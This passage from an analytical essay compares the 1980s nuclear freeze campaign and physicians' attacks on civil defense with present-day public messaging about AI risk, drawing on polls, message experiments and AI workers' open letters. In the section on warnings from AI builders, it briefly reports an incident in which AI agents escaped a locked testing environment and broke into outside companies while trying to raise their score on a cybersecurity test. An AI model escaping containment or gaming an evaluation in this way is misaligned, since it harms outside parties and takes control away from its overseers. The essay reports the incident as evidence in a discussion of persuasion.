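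These are correlations, and a teenager's despair about missiles may come from being unhappy in general. Despair in this sense is also bleaker than the physicians' message, since the activists who expected to die in a war thought they could prevent it. But the physicians needed listeners to accept that nobody could protect them in a war, and not to conclude that war was coming anyway. The students' answers suggest that some people did conclude this and withdrew from politics.

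### Favoring shelters and treaties together

Losing faith in shelters is most likely to lead people to demand treaties if they see the two as alternatives. Most Americans apparently did not see them that way. In Nehnevajsa's 1987 survey, 80 percent rejected the statement that no civil defense program makes sense because it could not save enough people, and 14 percent accepted it. FEMA paid for the survey, which could raise suspicions of loaded questions, but people tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, and that would have favored the critics here. When interviewers reversed the statement, 76 percent agreed that civil defense could save many lives.

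The same people were gloomy about surviving a war. Their answers show how both views could fit together:

| Situation in a nuclear war | Average rating of local survival chances (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| As things stood | 27 |
| In fallout shelters | 42 |
| In blast shelters | 50 |
| After evacuation | 54 |
| After evacuation, in fallout shelters | 58 |

They thought good protection would double their neighbors' chances of survival, and that they did not have it. This makes the Gallup trend harder to interpret. Someone who rates her chances as poor may think that shelters are useless, as PSR said, or only that the government has failed to build any. The second belief could just as well lead her to demand more civil defense, and in 1987 two-thirds wanted the government to spend more on protecting people from nuclear war.

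Support for evacuation plans and willingness to relocate hardly changed during the campaign. In 1978, 78 percent of people wanted the government to have evacuation plans, and 77 percent did in 1987. The share who said they would leave if the president recommended it went from 70 to 73 percent. The share who said they would leave without being told rose from 43 to 58.5 percent, but the 1978 interviewers showed people a card with an "undecided" option, while the 1987 interviewers recorded that answer only if someone volunteered it. In both years, about a third said they would stay.

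Public support for crisis relocation did not necessarily reflect confidence in it. In 1987, 57 percent said their area would not have enough time to evacuate, and 38 percent expected no warning at all. Many must have favored a plan that they doubted would work in time. Nehnevajsa's *Crisis Relocation* (1975) had already described the public's attitude as supportive but passive, and it takes little effort to tell an interviewer that one would evacuate.

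People who wanted evacuation plans mostly wanted arms control too. Eighty percent favored agreed reductions that left the United States and the Soviet Union about equal in strength. When they had to choose which better served national security, 64 percent chose arms control and 28 percent chose civil defense. When asked whether an agreement to stop producing nuclear weapons, a large part of the freeze, would make civil defense less needed, 38 percent said yes and 58 percent said no. This was the most useful question for judging whether losing hope of protection led people to collective demands.

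For the 38 percent, a treaty could partly replace shelters, so losing faith in shelters could reasonably make them want a treaty more. The majority behaved more like people who wanted both shelters and a treaty, and losing faith in shelters would change their support for a treaty little, if at all.

### The rise and decline of the freeze campaign

The nuclear freeze campaign began as a way to unite the peace groups. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggested that they all campaign for the same goal, and in 1980 she wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." That November, 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted on a freeze resolution, and 59 approved it. In March 1982, 88 percent of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for one.

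On June 12, 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. That year, campaigners delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures. In the fall, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, together home to about a third of the national electorate, voted on the nuclear freeze. It won in nine of the ten states and all but three of the localities.

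By November 1983 more than 370 city councils had endorsed the nuclear freeze, over nine times the 39 local governments that had rejected key parts of civil defense by June 1982. Even allowing for the later date, most of the city councils probably never refused an evacuation plan, so Cambridge, which openly connected its refusal to the freeze, was not typical.

Congress was slower to act. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and the House passed one by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but the Republican Senate blocked it. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credit the movement with Congress's earlier refusal, in December 1982, to fund immediate production of the MX missile. They call this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history, though they acknowledge that the votes only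 delayed the money. The MX was also unpopular in its own right. A poll for TIME that month found that only 35 percent wanted to produce it, so members of Congress could have voted against the missile with little thought of the freeze.

The same poll shows that some of the freeze's support was shallow. A month after the movement's victories in the November elections, 39 percent of registered voters agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" its leaders, and only 32 percent considered the movement genuinely grass-roots. The share who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself fell from 71 to 59 percent between October and December. Expectations of survival can't have changed much in two months, so people's views on arms evidently depended on other things.

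The Democratic Party put a nuclear freeze in its 1984 platform, and its candidate, Walter Mondale, lost to Reagan in a landslide. Press attention had been falling since 1983. The freeze campaign lost momentum and in 1987 merged with an older group, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. People had not regained hope of surviving a nuclear war, so renewed faith in protection does not explain the campaign's decline.

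### Who had heard the physicians

PSR supported the freeze and grew quickly. It had about 4,000 physicians in the spring of 1981 and more than 30,000 doctors and medical students when D Magazine profiled members of its Dallas chapter during the years of the MX dispute. Those 30,000 members equaled at most 8 percent of the country's 371,000 active physicians, and the doctors alone were a smaller share.

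Growth was also uneven. The Dallas members said that few local doctors took part. One of them, Robert Fine, had just lectured twice to nurses and physicians outside the area and reported that they did not want to talk about nuclear weapons. His account suggests that not everyone who heard PSR's message joined the campaign.

The prediction that demand rose most among the physicians' listeners remains untested, because no pollster seems to have compared the views of people who had heard a PSR speaker with everyone else's. Indirect evidence counts slightly against it. PSR's symposia, campus talks and journal articles must have reached educated people more than others, yet Fiske reports that support for the freeze barely differed by education, income, age or sex. The physicians' message could still have increased activism, since a few thousand new organizers would not visibly change the results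 of a national poll.

### Other explanations for the campaign

A simpler account is that people became politically active because war seemed more likely, whether or not they expected to survive it. Powell averaged polls on whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The average peaked at about 40 percent in 1982, the year of the New York demonstration and the state votes, and had fallen to 22.5 percent by 1991. These averages are crude because the poll questions covered different periods, from "the next few years" to the indefinite future. But they rise and fall roughly with the campaign, unlike expectations of survival.

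These figures also make it uncertain how many Americans expected to die in a nuclear war. In an interview, Sandman put the share at half or more by combining those who thought war likely with those who did not expect to survive one. But if only 40 percent thought war likely, no more than 40 percent could have held both beliefs. Sandman acknowledged that the numbers are higher for longer time frames.

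The government gave people reasons to think war was coming. *Medical profession and nuclear war* concludes that activism among health professionals usually followed policies that raised the perceived risk of nuclear conflict. Reagan's officials talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. Reagan evidently saw that this talk was damaging, since from April 1982 he repeatedly said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." But his administration cannot have started the movement, because the western Massachusetts towns voted on the day the country elected him, three months after Carter's Directive 59 leaked.

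The proposal's simplicity also helped. People could understand a freeze without knowing about warheads or throw weights, and it would have applied equally to the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1987 survey, 80 percent backed equal reductions, but only 35 percent wanted their own country to stop producing weapons whether or not the Soviets agreed. That gap of about 45 points is larger than the change in expected survival since the 1950s. People could even support both the freeze and Reagan's buildup. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports a Gallup poll in which most evangelicals approved of his nuclear arms policies but would also support a freeze under the right conditions.

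Campaigners also did not always argue that protection was hopeless. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, a 1982 broadcast, played a commercial made for use against Congressman Bob Michel of Illinois. It warned that a computer could start a nuclear war by accident and presented the freeze as the way to escape this threat. A viewer who fully trusted her basement to protect her could still have found that persuasive. No television station in six of the campaign's target areas had yet agreed to sell time for such commercials, while a 25-minute film featuring Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was due to appear in 40 states. Paid television therefore probably explains little of the campaign's success.

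The freeze campaign owed much more to existing organizations. Three religious peace groups published the "Call" with Forsberg's institute in 1980. The Roman Catholic Church, the National Council of Churches, several large Protestant denominations and the biggest teachers' union later endorsed the campaign. Vermonters who favored the freeze did not have to start a group or find a hall, because town meetings were already going to take place. In the TIME poll, 54 percent thought the movement mostly involved people who had often protested before. This was only the respondents' impression, but it agrees with Fiske's finding that antinuclear activists tended to be active in other politics.

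The press's influence is harder to judge because coverage both spread the idea and responded to the campaign. A million people demonstrating in New York was news in itself, and reporters may have lost interest after 1983 because the campaign had stalled in the Senate.

Some of the campaign's growth fits the claim that losing hope of protection led people to collective demands. In April 1982 a group called Ground Zero, founded by Roger Molander, held a week of events around the country to demonstrate that American cities had no defense against nuclear weapons. Some observers believe the week helped build the crowd in New York two months later. Doctors and other campaigners were thus widely spreading the message that nobody could protect the public in the months when the movement was growing fastest. But fear of Reagan, the simple proposal and the support of the churches came at the same time,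 and no poll separates their effects from that of the message. Of these, the growing fear that war was likely fits the campaign's timing best, and the proposal and the churches' support explain why that fear turned into votes for one demand.

### Whether the shelter plans mobilized people

FEMA may have led more people to become activists than PSR did. The government had to tell people where they would drive, which gave councils a specific plan to debate and newspapers one to ridicule, such as a drive to Greenfield or Webster Springs. TIME called many of FEMA's ideas "starkly irrational" when it reported that Reagan's $252 million request was 90 percent above the previous year's budget. If people shared the Center for Defense Information's view that the program was part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war, an evacuation plan alarmed them because it suggested that the government expected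 to need it, not because the plan would fail.

The history of the physicians' argument supports this view. PSR's founders made the same medical case in 1962, and many doctors responded by helping with civil defense. Twenty years later, doctors who heard it joined the opposition. The argument had not changed much by then, but the government had changed its plans and the way it talked about war.

It is hard to credit FEMA with the freeze's support for two reasons. First, the freeze was winning town votes in November 1980, sixteen months before Reagan proposed his seven-year civil defense program, although relocation planning had begun under Carter. Second, most people liked the idea of evacuation plans. Only 9 percent in the 1987 survey agreed that civil defense makes war more likely by signaling to the Soviets that America is preparing to start one. But 30 percent agreed that such programs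 make people more anxious, and Boyer describes official civil defense as one source of nuclear anxiety in the 1950s too.

After the Berlin crisis, the Kennedy administration spent the equivalent of $920 million in 1982 dollars on civil defense, more than three and a half times Reagan's request, and set off a rush for shelter advice. Alarm in those years also led to political action. People campaigned against nuclear tests, PSR's founders among them, and the atmospheric test ban followed in 1963. Taken alone, the rush for shelter advice could support the claim that losing hope of protection led people to collective demands. Fewer people in 1961 rated their chances of survival as poor, and they may have turned to shelters because they still thought shelters could protect them.

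In the 1980s, FEMA's plans probably gave local opponents something specific to reject. PSR supplied the reasons for rejecting it. Neither would have been much use alone to a councilor in Cambridge. The million people in New York were demanding a halt to the weapons, so the evacuation plans can have been only a small part of their grievance.

### Concern, redirected effort and a new way to act

Losing hope of protection could have had several effects that are easy to confuse. It could have made people more concerned about nuclear war, led them to shift their effort from preparation to politics, or given a few people a political role they would not otherwise have found.

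Concern about nuclear war clearly grew around 1980, and vivid accounts of what a bomb would do may have contributed, but the evidence that hopelessness caused the increase is poor. Pessimism about survival had been building for decades, including the quiet years after 1963, and worry in the 1980s changed more visibly with signs that war was near. In a March 1982 poll in Powell's collection, 49 percent said they were concerned but tried to put nuclear war out of their minds, and only 19 percent said they thought and worried about it frequently.

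There is even less evidence that people redirected effort from civil defense to collective demands, which they could have done only if they were already preparing. In the fallout-shelter years, a Gallup poll in TIME's *One in Five Getting Ready* found that 12 million families had done something to prepare, usually by storing food. But *Public's perception of local civilian defense efforts and facilities* found that by 1968 the public supported the government's planning but had not taken the steps it required. In 1987, only 31 percent of people with basements had thought about using theirs as a fallout shelter. The physicians' attacks on shelters could therefore hardly have freed much private effort for other uses. Some effort may have moved within one government office, when Cambridge told its civil defense director to campaign for disarmament.

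The best supported of these effects is that a small minority gained a new way to act. This does not require any change in national opinion, because movements are small. The 2.3 million signatures on the freeze petitions came from about 1 percent of Americans, while 14 percent in the 1987 survey thought no civil defense program made sense. A small part of that group could have supplied every signature. Nehnevajsa had warned the government in 1975 that even a small group of opponents could matter if they were articulate, and physicians were about as articulate and well placed as opponents could be. Doctors who accepted the message that medicine could do little after a nuclear attack still had a professional reason to be useful, and PSR gave them something to do.

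Most of PSR's 30,000 members may have distrusted the arms race before they heard the physicians' counts of hospital beds, in which case the message gave them an argument and an organization but did not change their views. Marilyn Braun is one of the few people for whom it is possible to tell whether losing faith in the plans came before public action. In her case it did. Southern Exposure reports that she began to doubt FEMA's objectivity about two and a half years before she testified to Congress.

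## What this suggests for messages about AI risk

People who warn the public about AI face much the same choice as PSR's speakers did. They can tell listeners how to protect themselves, say that no protection exists, or ask them to change what companies and governments do. The choice is harder than it was for nuclear war because AI could do many kinds of harm, and people can protect themselves against only some of them. A mother can hang up on a caller who has cloned her son's voice, and she may be able to train for new work if AI takes over her job, but she can do nothing at home about an AI system that kills everyone.

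### What AI messages tell people they can do

Much everyday advice about AI offers protective efficacy by explaining, for instance, how to tell whether a video is real or which skills will keep a worker employable. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies protection motivation theory to such advice. Students can check AI-generated material on their own, just as smokers can quit on their own.

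Some people may have too much confidence in such protection. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 56 percent were confident that they could tell real video from AI-generated video. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* presents that figure as comical. In the same poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent feared for their own, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Many people evidently expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not theirs. Americans in the 1980s were much more pessimistic about their own chances in a nuclear war.

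Extinction warnings about AI offer no protection. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that the post had 104 million views. Someone who read only those words learned who was to blame but not what to do. Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher’s Warning Worry You?* (2026), a petition that appeared two weeks later, quotes another warning that AI could "kill us all" and asks visitors whether hearing this makes them more worried. Visitors can add their names, but the petition makes no demand.

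Other messages are calls for collective action. Wiblin (2026) wrote *Feel powerless about AI risk?* for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. Wiblin asked readers to talk candidly to friends and colleagues, post their views online, and write to, call and visit their elected representatives. These are specific tasks for what Lown called an "aroused and informed citizenry."

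A message can also offer both kinds of efficacy. *Share Your Story*, a 2026 survey by the media advocacy group Free Press, lets people ask for help identifying deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and report that they are organizing against a nearby data center.

We can also use the earlier table of beliefs about preventing and surviving nuclear war to sort messages about AI risk, if its columns refer to one harm at a time.

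| | "I can protect myself from this harm" | "I cannot protect myself from this harm" |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens have a part in preventing it** | A Free Press supporter who learns to spot deepfakes and also organizes for rules on AI | Wiblin's advice on catastrophic risk |
| **Citizens have no part in preventing it** | Advice to check videos or retrain | Coxon's warning, taken alone; the Irreplaceable petition |

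The inactive majority of the 1980s belonged in the bottom right cell. Warning people in that cell may still be useful if it gets them thinking about the danger and someone else then gives them a demand to support.

### Concern and priority

Americans are worried about AI and want the government to act. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The total of 77 percent happens to match the share that supported a two-sided nuclear freeze. An AP-NORC poll the following month found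 that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Few people treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and left AI off their list, so only about 2 percent expected extinction and put AI on it. The share naming AI was therefore

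- 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7 percent of voters who thought extinction likely;
- (6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 27) ≈ 5 percent of everyone else.

Both results are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on which issues voters ranked highly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in another poll, in September, ranked AI last of 13 issues. The same voters said the public should decide AI's future, but that poll was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

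These rankings understate concern somewhat. A voter who named the economy because AI might take her job would not count as naming AI. The rankings also can't show whether a movement is growing, since one as small as the freeze campaign would barely affect them. A small group was demonstrating outside New York's City Hall for restrictions on AI in the same month that SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) asked in its subtitle why nobody had moved.

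Pollsters have asked people how much control they have over AI, but apparently not whether they think citizens can influence AI policy. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that a majority felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. New Space Economy gives Pew's figure as 57 percent and says that 61 percent wanted more control, up from 55 percent in 2024. These questions are closer to measuring protective efficacy than political efficacy, because someone who can't avoid AI at work might still think that Congress would listen.

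Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Someone may believe that letters can get a law passed and still expect the law to fail, so a campaign has to persuade people both that the government will respond and that its response will help. Voting may not seem like much of a remedy either, since few people in the AP-NORC poll thought one party would handle AI better than the other. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

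### Experiments on AI warnings

In the largest recent comparison of AI messages, those about everyday harms did best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs came first on average and children second. Existential risk came last overall and only fourth of the six even among people aged 18 to 24.

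This method ranks the messages but doesn't measure how much effect any of them would have. The ranking could be the same whether the top message led one person in ten thousand to call a senator or led to mass protests. The themes also differ in more than efficacy. A parent can limit a child's use of a chatbot, but she can also picture that harm more easily than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. They work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, so they have an interest in finding a message that mobilizes people, but no obvious interest in favoring messages about jobs over messages about extinction.

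They also cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilized the public, though surveys of its audience give that claim mixed support at best.

An early experiment, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, came closer to varying political efficacy. The researcher randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article on catastrophic AI risk. One article covered only the dangers, another was more hopeful, and the third mixed the two. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it the most, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article were also more confident that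 regulation would work, which may explain part of their support.

This fits wider research on fear appeals, which finds that a frightening message is more effective when people learn that the remedy works. But fear also predicted support for regulation, so the experiment gives campaigners no reason to avoid evoking fear. The experiment did not measure whether readers thought they could help bring about regulation, or whether they would do anything beyond seeking information and talking about the subject.

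*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of 89 people at an event at Harvard, where PSR had held its symposium in 1980. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Respondents' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the result doesn't show how the general public would react. The survey also measured only what people believed and how high a priority they thought the risk should be, not what they did in the following month.

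That omission could be serious. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which 14,779 people talked to AI models that tried to change their attitudes or get them to act, for instance by signing a real petition. How well a conversation changed attitudes did not predict how well it changed behavior. All eight strategies aimed at behavior changed it more than the strategy that was best at changing attitudes. The experiments did not test speeches or articles about AI risk. Still, the warning that most raises people's estimates of the risk of extinction may not be the one most likely to get them to act.

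Researchers have studied collective efficacy in messages that promote beneficial uses of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports that the effect of messages about scientific agreement varied with people's "collective scientific efficacy". But no known experiment on AI risk separates personal from collective efficacy, so the history of civil defense remains some of the best available evidence on how the two interact.

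### Warnings from the people who build AI

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier." According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The total passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) later gave it as 1,324.

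Like PSR's doctors, the signatories warned of a danger they understood better than most people. They may also know more about their proposed remedy than the doctors knew about theirs. A cardiologist had no special knowledge of how to verify a missile treaty, but an engineer who trains large models should have some idea how an outsider could tell whether a company had stopped training them.

But the doctors said they could not treat the victims of a nuclear war, while AI employees help build what they warn about. A listener can ask an Anthropic engineer why she goes to work, a question Howard Hiatt didn't face because he didn't make warheads. The signatories have an answer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by refusing,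 whatever the others do. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, so it needs a government to slow its competitors too. Supporters of a two-sided freeze reasoned in much the same way about the Soviet Union.

Not everyone will accept that answer. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is. This gives people a reason to discount the warnings, though it doesn't make them false, just as PSR's politics didn't make its bed counts wrong. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

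Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some evidence of the effect on audiences. The research firm had separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

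For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious called the persuasive effect "sizable" but gave no figures, and it had also changed other parts of the script. The result is plausible because a listener who distrusts Altman doesn't have to take his word that the break-in matters. The physicians had a similar advantage when they used the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for Detroit.

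AI employees can also put pressure on their own companies. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a different letter, asking their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were more like the hospital staff whose dissent kept four Boston-area hospitals out of the Pentagon's drill. A warning from employees who also refuse some of the work would be harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

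The July letter was harder for the public to take up as a demand than the freeze. Its signatories wanted tools for a slowdown that might become necessary. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was also conditional, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future." Officials may find a conditional request easier to accept than a demand for an immediate halt, and building the tools early makes sense if they take years to develop. But a town meeting would find such a request difficult to vote on, and a worried citizen would still need someone to tell her which bill to support.

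### Matching the message to the harm

Campaigners shouldn't tell people that a protection is useless if it works. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) weakened its case by rejecting all civil defense, even against fallout far from the explosions. Telling people that they can't protect themselves from AI would be just as wrong, because they can guard against voice-cloning scams and could lose money if they believe they can't.

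On jobs, a campaigner could accurately say that retraining may protect one worker but can't protect everyone if there are fewer jobs than people who want them. On extinction, it is true that no personal precaution would work, but saying so probably adds little, because hardly anyone is counting on one. Suppose a man thinks a private bunker gives him a 5 percent chance of surviving an AI catastrophe. By the earlier calculation of what a shelter and a petition are worth, if he loses faith in the bunker, the value to him of preventing the catastrophe rises by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. A speaker therefore has little to gain by spending ten minutes on why bunkers fail.

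Campaigners would make better use of the time by asking for a specific policy. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the Engagious groups supported six policies, including federal tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a switch to turn off a company's AI in a crisis. Conservatives accepted the specific rules more readily than "more regulation." Campaigners may therefore not have to convince people that extinction is likely before asking them to back a safety rule.

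Campaigns need more than support, though, as the freeze campaign found. A listener who agrees that companies should report dangerous incidents may still not know how to help. A campaign could ask her, for example, to call her senator's office before Thursday's vote on incident reports. She may feel able to make that call even if she thinks she has no influence over AI in general.

The request should also address concerns about China. Some conservative men in the focus groups feared that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, and most of them favored a binding international agreement. Americans took a similar view of nuclear weapons in 1987, when far more wanted equal reductions than a one-sided halt. The United States can adopt a rule on incident reports by itself, but a call for a halt is likely to win more support if it covers both countries.

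AI campaigners have another problem that the freeze campaign did not. The public had no everyday use for missiles, but 85 percent of people who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to a YouGov survey that SmarterArticles cites. A campaign against new and more powerful models should say, if it is true, that it does not want to take away the ones people already use.

Finally, listeners need evidence that the action can work. Wiblin argues that only a few thousand people have the expertise to build superintelligent AI, and that they depend on complex machines made in a handful of factories and housed in enormous buildings at known locations. A government could therefore stop the race if it made this its top priority. This is a good answer to someone who thinks regulating AI is technically hopeless. It is less help to the woman in a liberal focus group who asked,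 "Who's regulating the regulators?" She would need to hear who will inspect the companies and what happens if they cheat.

Wiblin's case that the public can make governments act is weaker. Politicians do fear blame for disasters. But large majorities already wanted slower development in the fall of 2026, and Wiblin concedes that the issue did not yet matter enough to them. Bores lost his race for Congress after the AI industry made him one of its main targets. Campaigners who hide such defeats will lose credibility when listeners hear about them, and would do better to explain what a campaign can win despite them.

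### Personal precautions as a way into politics

The opposing view is that campaigners should start with what people can do for themselves. Many AI precautions are easy and useful, and a person who learns to check a suspicious call has also begun to think about AI. Sandman and Valenti thought nuclear activism often began with a small act, and that people then looked for reasons to continue. Someone who finds that her precautions don't always work may want a law. Marilyn Braun turned against FEMA's plans after years of trying to make them protect people.

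The message tests give this view some support, since messages about jobs and children did better than those about extinction. Engagious also recommends starting with current problems before moving to future catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to independent audits and pre-release tests, which could later help with catastrophic risks, but they acknowledge that such a campaign could stop at age limits. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that these narratives did not reduce concern about present harms, so people seem able to worry about both.

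The best evidence against starting with precautions comes from the same researchers' focus groups. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought they were responsible for retraining or protecting their own position. A campaign that urges workers to learn new skills may confirm that belief. This resembles PSR's fear that shelters would make people complacent. But participants may have felt responsible for retraining without being confident that it would work. Taking away what confidence they had could leave them blaming themselves for a problem they couldn't solve.

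A precaution can come with an explanation of what it can't do. A union could offer its members a retraining course and tell them that it will help some find work, but that only a contract or a law can limit how fast the employer replaces everyone else. Most Americans in 1987 wanted both civil defense and arms control, so useful advice about AI seems unlikely to generally turn people away from politics. Retraining is the case most worth testing, because it can take years of effort that a worker might otherwise spend on organizing.

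### An experiment on both kinds of efficacy

Researchers could adapt the shelter experiment proposed earlier to AI and vary political efficacy too. They would need a harm that precautions sometimes protect against. Extinction is unsuitable because researchers could not truthfully tell one group that a precaution would save them. A better choice would be a cyberattack by AI agents that cuts off a city's electricity for three weeks. Stored food and water might sustain a family in a house with its own well, but not in an apartment tower whose pumps had stopped.

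All participants would read the same description of the attack and of a bill requiring independent tests of powerful AI models. Half would also read about households whose supplies lasted, and the other half about households whose supplies ran out. Within each half, some would read about a citizens' campaign that had changed a technology law, and the rest about one that had failed.

The researchers would invite participants to write a message to their member of Congress about the bill, and count how many sent one. The invented percentages below show a result that would support the physicians.

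| | Read about a successful campaign | Read about a failed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplies would last** | 10% send a message | 5% send a message |
| **Supplies would run out** | 15% send a message | 5% send a message |

Here, losing hope of protection makes people more active, but only if they think politics can work. The size of this effect is the difference between the changes in the two columns:

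(15 − 10) − (5 − 5) = 5 percentage points.

If helplessness spreads from one belief to the other, fewer people in the bottom row would send messages, even after reading about a successful campaign. If the two beliefs are mostly unrelated, the rows would be about the same. The researchers would need about 980 people in each group, or roughly 3,900 altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the five-point effect in the table.

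As in the shelter experiment, another group should read nothing about protection, and everyone should receive complete information afterwards. The researchers should also offer everyone a free guide to storing food and water. If people who stopped trusting supplies asked for fewer guides and sent more messages, they would probably have shifted their effort from preparation to politics. A second invitation a month later would show whether the effect lasted, and separate results for men and women would show whether fear again discouraged men.

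The researchers should use a separate sample to check that each text changed only the intended belief, because asking people about political influence just before the invitation could itself lead them to write. If the results did not differ between rows, campaigners could tell people the truth about their precautions, encouraging or not, without worrying that fewer would write to Congress.
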